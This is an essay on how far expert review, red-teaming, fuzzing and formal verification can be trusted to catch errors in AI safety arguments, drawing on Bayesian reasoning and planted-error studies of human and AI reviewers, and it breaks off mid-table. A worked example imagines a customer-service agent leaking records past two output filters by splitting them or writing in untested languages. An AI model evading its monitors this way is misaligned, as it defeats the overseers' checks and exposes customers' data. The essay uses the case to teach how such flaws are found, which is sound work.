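# How far expert review can be trusted to catch errors in AI safety arguments and proofs

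## What can go wrong in a safety argument, and four ways to check it

An AI safety argument is a chain of reasoning for a claim about how dangerous or safe AI systems are. Some are mathematical, with theorems and proofs, and others are written in prose that relies on test results. They come from universities, AI companies and independent institutes, and their conclusions range from "this model is safe enough to release" to "machines much more capable than people would escape human control". A company or regulator that wants a stricter format may ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

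Most people who hear a safety claim cannot check it themselves, so they rely on experts who have read the argument for it. An endorsement is a reviewer's statement that the argument has no serious flaw, or a silence that others interpret that way. It applies to the argument, which can fail even when its conclusion is true. In one section of a February 2026 risk report, the AI company Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section and judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish that conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release.

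In logic, an argument is valid if its premises, if true, would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Few arguments about AI can meet the standard of soundness, since they depend on measurements and forecasts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use a looser standard for safety cases, under which every deductive step must be valid and every inference from evidence must pass a credibility threshold that the assessors set in advance.

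### Four layers, and what is missing from all of them

A safety argument has four parts: the statement, the assumptions, the steps from the assumptions to the statement, and the link from the statement to real AI systems. Any one can fail even if the other three are sound.

The statement is the claim exactly as the author worded it, and it goes wrong when the wording means something other than what the author intended. A single word can cause this. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) cites a translation of mathematics into formal language in which "odd" became "prime". The software accepted the new statement because it was well-formed. A proof of it would have been correct, but it would have proved a claim about primes instead of odd numbers.

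A valid argument can reach a false conclusion if one of its assumptions is false, and unwritten assumptions are the hardest to question. Barrett and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that promises to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support the promise, about monitoring, revising the safety case and the emergency protocol. The promise follows from them only if no time passes between one activity and the next. Once that condition is written down, a reviewer can question it. A theorem can also rest on assumptions that no case could satisfy, which makes it true but uninformative. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives an example from kinetic theory, the physics of gases, where human reviewers caught a machine-checkable statement that held only trivially.

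A safety argument can go wrong in its steps, when an inference is invalid. According to *ProofStudio* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts after a sign error invalidated an argument and two proofs that depended on it. Equivalent errors are harder to see in prose. Barrett and colleagues name circularity, where the conclusion is already among the premises, and equivocation, where a key term changes its meaning. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters, or doubts about a safety case, into seven categories and describes logical fallacies as often subtle and difficult to identify. Longer arguments also require more confidence in each necessary part to reach the same overall confidence. In a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of them necessary, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the whole required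 99.3% confidence in each.

The link applies an argument's conclusion to the real world. A theorem can be correctly proved and still have no bearing on the case at hand. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), an assessor concludes that a model is poor at finding security holes because it failed a set of test tasks. This inference holds only if the tasks and test conditions are representative of the real world. Mathematicians face the same problem whenever they model something. *Designability of RNA Targets with Up to Two Length-2 Helices* (2026) warns that none of the checks on its machine-checked theorem establishes biological realism, or anything else outside the formal model. A theorem about an idealised AI agent needs the same warning.

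A safety argument can also fail because its author overlooked something, and a reviewer can miss the omission while checking and agreeing with every line. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives two cases from physics. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied the bulk of the energy. The safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven relied on the fact that cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions in nature, with no visible disaster. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that even if such collisions did destroy planets, every living observer would still be on a planet that had so far escaped. They repaired the argument and put the risk below one in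 a trillion per year, so the collider was no more dangerous than its operators had thought, but the experts who relied on the original report had missed the gap.

Part of METR's criticism of Anthropic was of this kind. Anthropic's argument dealt with AI that fully automates research. METR's reviewers pointed out that a large speed-up could come before full automation and add to the danger.

### Four ways of checking

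In informal expert review, specialists read an argument and say whether they find it sound. They have no duty to break it. Much of this happens on online forums, where researchers post their work and others comment. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for research on aligning AI with human values, call forum feedback extremely uneven, often without deep expert review for anything but the most popular posts. (They have a rival product to promote, though the complaint is easy to believe.)

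Other authors send a draft to a few colleagues before publication and thank them at the end. The founders did this in their announcement, *An alignment journal coming soon*, where they thank three researchers for support and feedback and take responsibility for any mistakes. Readers of such a note learn who looked at the text, but not what they checked.

Journals and conferences appoint referees. The founders of one journal describe the reviewers at machine learning conferences as "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated", and plan to pay their own reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. Correctness is first on their list of acceptance criteria, but they do not assume that a referee who recommends publication endorses the paper. A company may also invite outsiders to review its safety report, as Anthropic did with METR, and may show them material that the public never sees.

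In adversarial checking, a person or program searches for a counterexample or a failure. The method can be applied to any argument, and the searcher need not follow the reasoning. One common technique is fuzzing, in which a program feeds a system many generated inputs until something breaks. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends it for testing formal statements as well as software. A counterexample is valuable because others can check it without trusting whoever found it. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, since it covers only the places where somebody looked.

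Red-teaming an argument means assigning people or AI systems to attack it and rewarding them for the flaws they show. Ord and colleagues propose dividing a risk assessment between a "blue" team that tries to be objective and a "red" team of devil's advocates that tries to demonstrate a risk, with repeated rounds of mutual criticism. Barrett and colleagues want "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the developer, arguing that developers have blind spots about their own systems. Red-teamers read the same text as an informal reviewer but have the opposite incentive. Their objections may be wrong, so somebody has to judge them.

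In formal verification, the author writes a claim and its proof in a logical language, using a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, and a computer checks every step. The part of the software that accepts or rejects proofs is called the kernel, and its designers keep it small so that there is little to trust. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file. The most important condition for readers, given in Lean's reference manual, is that the check is meaningful only to someone who believes the formal statement matches its intended meaning. Readers must still compare the two, but this is much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter. Proof assistants can also have faults, but these are rarer.

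### One bad argument, checked four times

Suppose a firm wants an AI agent to answer customers' messages and has to show that the agent will not give away customer records. Two filter programs read every outgoing message and stop any that contains a record. The firm's argument has a flaw in each layer and one omission.

| Layer | What the firm writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | "Safe" means that no message with a complete customer record reaches an outsider. | The agent can send a record in two halves. |
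| Assumption | Each filter misses one such message in 100, and the two err independently. | One supplier built both filters from the same examples, so they tend to miss the same messages. |
| Step | Both filters therefore fail together once in 10,000 times, so the chance of a leak in a year is one in 10,000. | That is the chance per message. If the agent tries 5,000 times in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. |
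| Link | The filters performed this way in tests, so they will perform this way in service. | All the test messages were in English. The agent answers customers in twelve languages. |
| Omission | Nothing. | The agent copies each record it opens into a log, on a server that an outside contractor runs. |

A statistician who reads this as a favour will probably question the yearly figure, and may well ask why the filters should err independently. Whether anyone raises the half-records or the languages depends on who the readers are and how long they spend. Someone from the firm's IT department might think of the log. Informal review could catch any of the five flaws, but the procedure doesn't ensure that it will catch any of them.

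A tester could instead ignore the argument and send the filters a large number of messages. If the messages varied enough, the tester would quickly find the half-records and the weak languages. Counting how often both filters fail on the same message would also show that they are not independent. The tester would not see the slip in the arithmetic without reading it, but simulating a year of traffic would produce a different figure from the firm's. A search limited to messages would not reach the log.

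A red team has the text and a reason to attack every line. It is also the check most likely to find the log, because people who are paid for breaking the claim will naturally ask how else a record could get out. But outsiders have limited information, and would not know that one supplier built both filters unless the firm disclosed it.

Formal verification would certainly catch one flaw, because the kernel would reject the step from a single message to a whole year. It would accept the rest. The independence of the filters would at least appear in the file as an explicit hypothesis, which a reader could challenge. Eigner and colleagues recommend a perturbation test, which here means deleting that hypothesis and checking the proof again. If the proof still passes, the hypothesis was unnecessary. In this case the proof would fail, and the firm would learn how much depends on a fact it never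 investigated. The file would contain nothing about the test languages or the log.

### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer or method can fail by missing an error or by raising a false alarm, which is a report of an error that isn't there. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the reviewer or method reports. Suppose a reviewer sends the firm four objections. Three identify real flaws, in the yearly figure, the independence of the filters, and the languages. The fourth, that nobody tested long messages, is a false alarm because an appendix contains those tests. If the argument has five flaws, the reviewer's detection rate is 60%, and one in four objections was a false alarm.

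Either figure alone is easy to improve, since a reviewer can catch every error on the page by objecting to every line, or avoid false alarms by approving everything. False alarms also do harm beyond the time spent answering them, because authors who have dealt with many bad objections may dismiss a good one. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) asks critics to check an objection against the manuscript before anyone counts it as a defect. *Defeater Cards* (2026) asks anyone who dismisses a doubt about a safety case to record the reasons, so that later reviewers can audit the dismissal.

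When a reviewer finds no errors, the strength of that evidence depends on the reviewer's detection rate. It is good evidence for an argument if the reviewer catches nine errors in ten, but little evidence if they catch one in ten. Adding reviewers helps to the extent that they miss different errors, so a useful reviewer need not be a better thinker than the author, only likely to make different mistakes. Eigner and colleagues point out that two AI checkers that misread a claim in the same way will agree, and their agreement is no evidence that either has read it correctly.

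The detection rate for the firm's argument is easy to work out because the table lists its flaws. No such table exists for a real argument, so researchers who want to measure how well reviewers catch errors plant them in papers. The public knows even less, because it sees only that experts have endorsed an argument. The probability that an endorsed argument is sound depends on how often those experts pass flawed arguments, how often they pass sound ones, and how likely the argument was to be sound before they reviewed it.

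## How much an expert's endorsement should change a belief

Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a belief of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

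odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

For an endorsement, the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the endorsement is if the argument is sound than if it is flawed.

Suppose a reader thinks an argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and a reviewer endorses it. If that reviewer endorses 90% of sound arguments and 70% of fatally flawed ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29. The reader's odds should rise from 1:1 to 1.29:1, which takes the belief from 50% to 56%. If three such reviewers endorse the argument independently, the odds are multiplied by 1.29 three times, and the belief rises to 68%. A checker who also endorses 90% of sound arguments but only 10% of fatally flawed ones has a likelihood ratio of 9, so one endorsement from that checker raises the belief from 50% to 90%. It would take independent endorsements from nine of the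 ordinary reviewers to raise it as much.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One endorsement, reviewer misses 70% of flaws | 1.29 | 56% | 12.5% |
| Three independent endorsements from such reviewers | 2.13 | 68% | 19% |
| One objection from such a reviewer | 0.33 | 25% | 4% |
| One endorsement, checker misses 10% of flaws | 9 | 90% | 50% |

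An objection from the ordinary reviewer should change a belief much more than an endorsement, because that reviewer objects to 30% of flawed arguments and only 10% of sound ones. The starting belief also matters a great deal. If nine in ten arguments of a given kind have turned out to be wrong, even the good checker's endorsement raises the probability that a new one is right to only 50%.

These rates are invented, but the arithmetic shows why it isn't enough to ask whether the reviewer is competent, as people often do. A brilliant reviewer who endorses everything out of politeness has a likelihood ratio of 1, so their endorsement should not change anyone's belief.

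### Reviewers who miss the same errors

Multiplying the three ratios was legitimate only because the reviewers were independent: given that the argument was flawed, one reviewer's failure to notice made the others no more likely to fail. Experts in a small field have often read the same papers and learned from the same people, so they tend to miss the same things. Statisticians measure such correlated errors with a number r, which is 0 if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. If r is the average over all pairs, then n reviewers are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones:

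effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula defines the effective number as the number of independent judgements whose average would have the same variance as the average of the correlated ones. If each judgement has variance s², the average of n independent judgements has variance s²/n. If every pair has correlation r, the average has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many reviewers join.

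*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a finding from Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, that a panel of nine AI judges can be worth about two independent votes. Putting 9 and 2 into the formula gives 1 + 8r = 4.5, so the correlation r is about 0.44. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.440 on a task in which the judges chose the better of two answers. In Kohli's main test, the correlation was 0.391 and the panel was worth 2.18 votes.

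That test used nine language models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but independent judges with the same error rates would have all been wrong on fewer than one. When the models agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single model on 71.8%, so adding the other eight models barely improved accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and using models from different companies barely helped.

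*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling e-commerce data, is more encouraging about panels. It applied Kohli's method to 21 judge configurations and found them worth about 2.6 votes, but the panel still beat every one of its members. Judges from different model families were also less alike (0.34) than judges from the same family (0.53).

The models' r = 0.44 cannot be applied directly to human experts. For panels of ten ordinary human labellers, Kohli estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice the figure for the models, assuming the labellers were interchangeable. Judging a pair of sentences is also very different from reading a forty-page argument, and the majority label is not always a correct answer, since people disagree about many of the pairs. Still, the formula gives a rough idea of how much correlation between reviewers could matter. Nine independent endorsements from the ordinary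 reviewer above would raise a 50% belief to about 91%. If the nine were equivalent to only two independent endorsements, they would raise it to about 62%.

### Why more reviewers stop helping

The usual argument for large panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters are each right more often than not and err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For example, if 25 reviewers are each wrong 30% of the time and err independently, a majority of them will be wrong only about 1.7% of the time.

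Now suppose that 5% of arguments contain a kind of flaw that nobody in the field knows to look for, so all 25 reviewers get those arguments wrong. If each reviewer is still wrong 30% of the time overall, the majority is wrong about 5.5% of the time, three times the rate for independent reviewers. Adding a thousand more reviewers would remove the extra half a percentage point but leave the 5%.

Unanimous agreement can even count against a conclusion. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, modelled police line-ups in which each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, so that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the probability of guilt started at 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise it to 95%. Past a certain point, each extra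 witness who agreed lowered it, because a long run of agreement is evidence that the line-up was biased.

Beyond some point, additional unanimous endorsements can lower a belief. If there is a 10% chance that a review is a formality in which everybody signs, and the ordinary reviewer's rates apply otherwise, unanimous endorsements raise a 50% belief to a peak of about 77% with ten reviewers, but only to 68% with twenty. A couple of named objections among the twenty would at least show that some of the reviewers were free to object.

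### When the argument itself is the main risk

Some safety arguments end in a very small number, such as a one in a million chance of catastrophe. Ord and colleagues pointed out that such a number is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is different from the probability of catastrophe. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

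Suppose an author calculates a risk of one in a million, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The possible flaw adds 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million, so the total risk is about eleven in a million, eleven times the author's figure. Lowering that figure would barely reduce the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. With the same two assumptions about flaws, the total would still be one in 100,000.

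Endorsements also matter for small risks because a good review lowers P(not A), the chance that the argument is flawed. If the ordinary reviewer from the first example endorses the argument, that chance falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.78 in 1,000, and the total risk is still about nine times the argued figure. If the endorsement comes from the checker who misses only 10% of flaws, the total risk falls to about twice the argued figure.

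One in 1,000 is, if anything, a low guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in top journals. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many seriously flawed papers are never retracted. They also examined the best-known calculation of the risk that the Brookhaven collider would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. That calculation put the risk below two in a billion per year. They counted around 30 steps in it, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed.

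"Probing the Improbable" answers several objections. One is that doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. That is true in principle, but an estimate near zero has almost no room to fall. (By the same logic, doubt about an argument that catastrophe is almost certain should lower the estimate.) Another is that no argument could ever satisfy this test. The paper's answer is that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both fail. The main analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider worked this way, with a separate safety argument in case black holes did not evaporate. A third objection is that the paper itself might be mistaken. By its calculation, even if there were a 90% chance of that, a reported risk of one in a billion should still rise to about one in ten million.

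The least certain part of this calculation is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. In the example above it was 1%. A critic who put it at 0.01% would get a total only 1.1 times the argued figure, too small a difference to cause concern. People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about exactly this number, and an expert's endorsement of the argument does not help settle it. For larger risks the correction hardly matters, since it might only change a 10% estimate to 10.001%.

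### How an outsider can judge experts

All of this assumes that the reader knows how good the reviewers are, but usually the reader has only their names and opinions. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

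A novice can seldom check an expert's argument directly, because most of its premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning out of the novice's reach. But a novice can watch a debate and notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which is some evidence of who knows more. Goldman concedes that this evidence is weak, since a well-coached speaker can look better informed than he is. Credentials are limited in a different way, because they depend on the judgement of established experts and so are also a form of expert agreement.

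If a second expert believes whatever a leader believes, his agreement is equally likely whether the leader is right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Goldman shows that this can hold even if the follower doesn't always agree. Someone who copies the leader only 80% of the time, or 40%, still adds nothing if that rate is the same when the leader is wrong. The second expert's agreement is evidence for the claim only if he would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. That could be because he ran his own experiment, or because he went through the leader's reasons, looked for objections the leader had not considered, and found answers to them. A novice who sees ten signatures on a statement needs to know how many of the signatories did this kind of checking.

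Philosophers disagree about how far Goldman's principle holds. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but denies that the principle holds in general and offers a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that even a copied opinion can carry information, because a person may check how reliable somebody is before copying them. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, keeps the principle but restates it in terms of prediction. He says that if you could have predicted with certainty that two people would agree, their shared opinion is worth as much as one. In his example, nobody can see a chicken's sex directly. Dawn judges it by the chicken's head movements, and millions of other people judge it by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time and everyone applies them perfectly. Dawn says the chicken is female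 and the millions say it is male. Barnett argues that an onlooker should be about 50% confident in each, because the millions all use one method. The example is deliberately artificial, but a field in which everyone checks arguments with the same short list of questions is fairly similar.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. A person who cannot predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the day an astronomer named, and a car owner can see whether the repair a mechanic suggested works. Claims about future AI systems are harder to score, because novices won't be able to check many of them until it is too late to be useful. Reviewing is easier to score than forecasting, though, because anyone could list the arguments a reviewer endorsed and note which later turned out to be wrong.

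### Chosen readers and silent doubters

Authors who want feedback usually ask people they know, who tend to share their assumptions and wish them well. This makes an endorsement weaker evidence, even if everyone is honest. For example, if these reviewers endorse 95% of sound arguments and 90% of flawed ones, one endorsement should raise a 50% belief to only about 51%.

Interests can have a similar effect. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may come from companies choosing to study their most promising drugs, but a reader who sees only the published reports can't tell how much.

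Doubters who keep quiet do more damage, because their opinions never reach the reader. Suppose ten independent reviewers have the ordinary rates. Eight endorse the argument, and two think it is flawed but say nothing, because writing up an objection takes hours and they might be wrong in public. Knowing only about the eight endorsements would raise a reader's confidence in the argument from 50% to 88%. Knowing about the two doubters as well would bring it down to 45%, slightly lower than before the review.

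*Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) states that someone who follows Bayes' rule learns nothing from one-sided evidence that would have arrived whether or not the claim was true. An author with enough acquaintances can always find three who like a draft. So the number of people who endorsed an argument means little without the number who read it, which authors hardly ever publish. They could easily fix this by listing everyone who received the draft and how each person replied, if at all.

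### Different mistakes or fewer mistakes

Defenders of informal expert review can fairly reply to some of this criticism that a reviewer who makes mistakes can still catch the author's, as long as the two make different ones.

Suppose an author catches 70 of a hundred possible flaws before publishing and misses 30. An equally skilled reviewer, who would also miss 30 of the hundred, finds nothing if he misses the same 30. If his misses are unrelated to hers, he finds about 21 of the flaws she left. A much better reviewer, who would miss only ten of the hundred, finds 20 if all ten are among the author's 30. A much better reviewer from the author's own group can therefore help, but a reviewer from another field who is only as skilled as the author may help more.

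But a reviewer who flips a coin also makes mistakes unrelated to anyone else's, and her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change a belief. The author has also already removed the flaws she finds easy to spot, so the remaining ones are likely to be harder than average for other people too. Kohli's data contain slight evidence of this. When he kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best models made their errors on the same hard items. However, difficulty for people, measured by how much the human labellers disagreed on each pair, explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved.

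Even reviewers who make mistakes independently need a decent detection rate unless there are many of them. If each misses 70% of fatal flaws, five reviewers will all miss a given flaw 17% of the time. It takes seven to do better than a single checker who misses 10%. But if each of the seven also objects to one sound argument in ten, more than half of sound arguments will draw at least one false alarm.

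## Experiments with planted errors: what human and AI reviewers find

Those examples assumed, for illustration, that reviewers miss 70% of fatal flaws. Experiments with planted errors can provide a measured rate, and medical journals were running them on their own reviewers in the 1990s. According to the medical website KevinMD (2013), the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* wrote a fictitious manuscript containing many errors in 1998 and sent it to 203 people. Most later experimenters have inserted errors into real papers, and many now test AI systems instead of people.

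### Reviewers at medical journals

The most detailed trial with human reviewers took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published reports of randomised controlled trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted 14 errors into each report, nine of which they classed as major. Of the journal's reviewers, 609 agreed to take part, unpaid and knowing that the papers belonged to a study. They had three weeks for each paper but spent a little under two hours on it, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a pooled analysis of several such trials.

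*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors planted in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. That is a detection rate of 29% to 33%.

The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns its participants. Few errors in such a trial are more serious, because random assignment is the reason to trust the comparison. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Schroter and colleagues warned editors not to assume that reviewers will find most major errors, especially those concerning a study's context.

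Reviewers varied widely around these averages. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, reports that the number of errors each reviewer caught in the first paper had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.9. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of catching each error, it would have been at most about 1.4. Some reviewers were therefore much better at this than others, or tried much harder. When an author publishes one reader's endorsement, the public can't tell how skilled or careful that reader was.

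Schroter and colleagues thought the papers were poor enough to reject, and 76% of the reviewers without training still recommended rejecting the second one. The other 24% chose from options that included major revision and publication without changes.

These verdicts make the reviewers look better than they were, because each paper contained nine major errors. A reviewer with an independent 29% chance of catching each error would catch at least one of the nine about 95% of the time. With only one major error in the paper, the same reviewer would miss it 71% of the time. A safety argument by careful authors is more likely to have one fatal flaw than nine, so the detection rate is the better guide.

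Reviewers' recommendations also depend on more than the errors they find. Some of the BMJ reviewers who noticed the biased randomisation did not recommend rejection. Two reviewers can find the same flaws but disagree about publication because one thinks that the authors could repair the paper or that the topic is important. They can also agree to accept a paper because both missed the same flaw. Comparing two committees' decisions on the same conference submissions therefore shows how consistent the committees are, but not how many errors they miss.

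### Reasons why a reviewer misses or omits an error

An earlier BMJ trial, *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), tested two popular proposals for improving reviews, which were to hide from reviewers who wrote the paper and to make reviewers sign their reports. The researchers modified an accepted paper and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Reviewers in every group commented on an average of two weaknesses, so neither measure helped them find more. Blinding may have made reviewers more lenient, since those who did not know who wrote the paper were less likely to recommend rejection. One group did not know it was taking part in an experiment, and its performance was not significantly different. This is some reassurance that the results of the later trial, in which everybody knew, were not distorted by that knowledge.

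Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, has described an experiment, probably this one, in which he inserted eight errors into a paper and none of 300 reviewers found more than five. One of the reviewers replied in a letter to Times Higher Education. This reviewer had told the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to write a fuller report. An experimenter would credit the reviewer with finding at most three errors, even if the reviewer had noticed all eight.

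Schroter and colleagues acknowledged that some reviewers in their trial may also have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject a paper, so the true detection rate was probably somewhat higher than 30%. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, and stopping early cannot explain what they missed.

How hard reviewers look for errors may also depend on what the paper concludes. Emerson, Warme and colleagues tested this in a trial with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. Each reviewer received one of two versions of a paper, identical except that one reported a positive finding and the other reported no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version and scored its methods higher. They also reported more errors in the no-difference version, although both versions had the same errors. *Positive-outcome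 bias in peer review* (2010), from the European Association of Science Editors, summarises the trial.

The trial studied reviewers' preference for positive results, which is different from agreement with a conclusion. But something similar could plausibly happen with AI safety arguments, because many reviewers have a strong opinion about the conclusion before reading the paper.

### Training and experience

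The BMJ trial mainly tested whether training helps reviewers. After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues gave one group a full day of training in person, sent another a package of exercises to work through alone, and gave a control group no training. On the second paper, two to three months later, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 in the control group. Trained reviewers therefore found almost one more error on average, but even the best group missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

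By the third paper, about six months after the training, the control group had improved and the differences were no longer statistically significant. But the self-taught group remained more willing than the control group to reject the papers (92% against 76% on the second paper, and 91% against 74% on the third). All three papers were bad, so the trial cannot show whether these reviewers had become better at recognising a bad paper or merely harsher.

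Of the workshop participants who answered the question, 81% thought the training would improve their reviews. But in the pooled analysis of four trials with 616 reviewers, training, mentoring and feedback did not improve the quality of reports, although results differed between trials and the uncertainty was wide. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, searched for such trials up to April 2022 and also noted that it is unclear whether the researchers measured review quality in a valid and reliable way.

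Planted errors partly solve that problem. When two people independently assessed the BMJ reviews, their agreement was 0.65 for overall quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.91 for the number of planted errors each review caught.

A reviewer's academic rank is weak evidence that they read a particular argument carefully. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, examined 2,856 reviews by 306 experienced reviewers, which editors had rated over four years. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal of research predicted a better review. According to KevinMD, younger reviewers tended to do slightly better. However, Schroter and colleagues cite earlier work that linked extended study of epidemiology and statistics to better reviewing. Editors' ratings also measure how useful a review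 was to the editor, which may have little to do with how many errors it caught.

### AI systems as reviewers

In the AI version of the experiment, an AI system reviews a damaged paper, and a different AI model usually decides whether any comment identifies a planted error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with two commercial reviewing tools. The models found nearly all the errors in his first attempt, so he made the next ones harder to find by deleting text as well as altering it. In one paper, he removed a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure, so readers could no longer judge whether the measure was good.

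The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its reasoning set to high, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Most of the others caught between 50 and 66, and Litvak cautions against drawing conclusions from differences of a few errors. Running the same model three times did not catch more errors. He also mentions a separate test in which University of Chicago researchers planted errors in papers from eight fields. Their best configuration caught 71.6%.

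GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 50 per paper, of which only about seven could correspond to planted errors. With less reasoning, the same model made 704 comments and caught five fewer errors. Litvak did not check whether the comments that didn't match planted errors were correct. They are probably a mix of real problems in the original papers and false alarms. Until someone sorts them, we can't tell how much of the 71% comes from skill and how much from objecting to almost everything.

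Pooling the systems helped much more than rerunning one of them. Together they caught 93 of the 100 errors. Litvak concludes that the models' mistakes are only partly correlated, and that running several models is a good way to find more problems. But even partial correlation limited the gain from pooling. If the 11 systems in his ranking had missed errors independently, at the rates he measured, all of them would have missed a given error only about once in 6,500 times, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100.

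All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration, a public record of the study's plan made before the data come in. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. None of the systems asked about this, as a careful referee would have. Litvak relates the result to AbsenceBench, a test of whether models can identify passages deleted from a document. Models do badly on it even when they have both the original and the shortened version, while a reviewer has only the shortened one.

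### Which errors AI systems catch

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test, planting 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. They made three damaged copies of each paper, with only four errors per copy to keep it closer to a real paper. The errors were of four types: misrepresented citations, wrong numbers, faulty mathematics and general problems such as a contradiction between the abstract and the body. Each type came in three grades of severity. For example, a subtle mathematical error was a flipped sign on a minor term, and a blatant one gave an equation absurd units.

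Zubeldia and colleagues built one of the twelve reviewers, Skepthical. It fetches the papers that a manuscript cites, checks equations with algebra software and recomputes numbers by running code. They froze its design one day before the astrophysics papers appeared, so they could not have tuned it to those papers. The other reviewers included three leading models. Each reviewed the papers once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of detailed instructions. For some of the reviewers, the table gives the percentage of planted errors that each found in the astrophysics papers.

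| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 4 | 13 | 2 | 27 | 12 |
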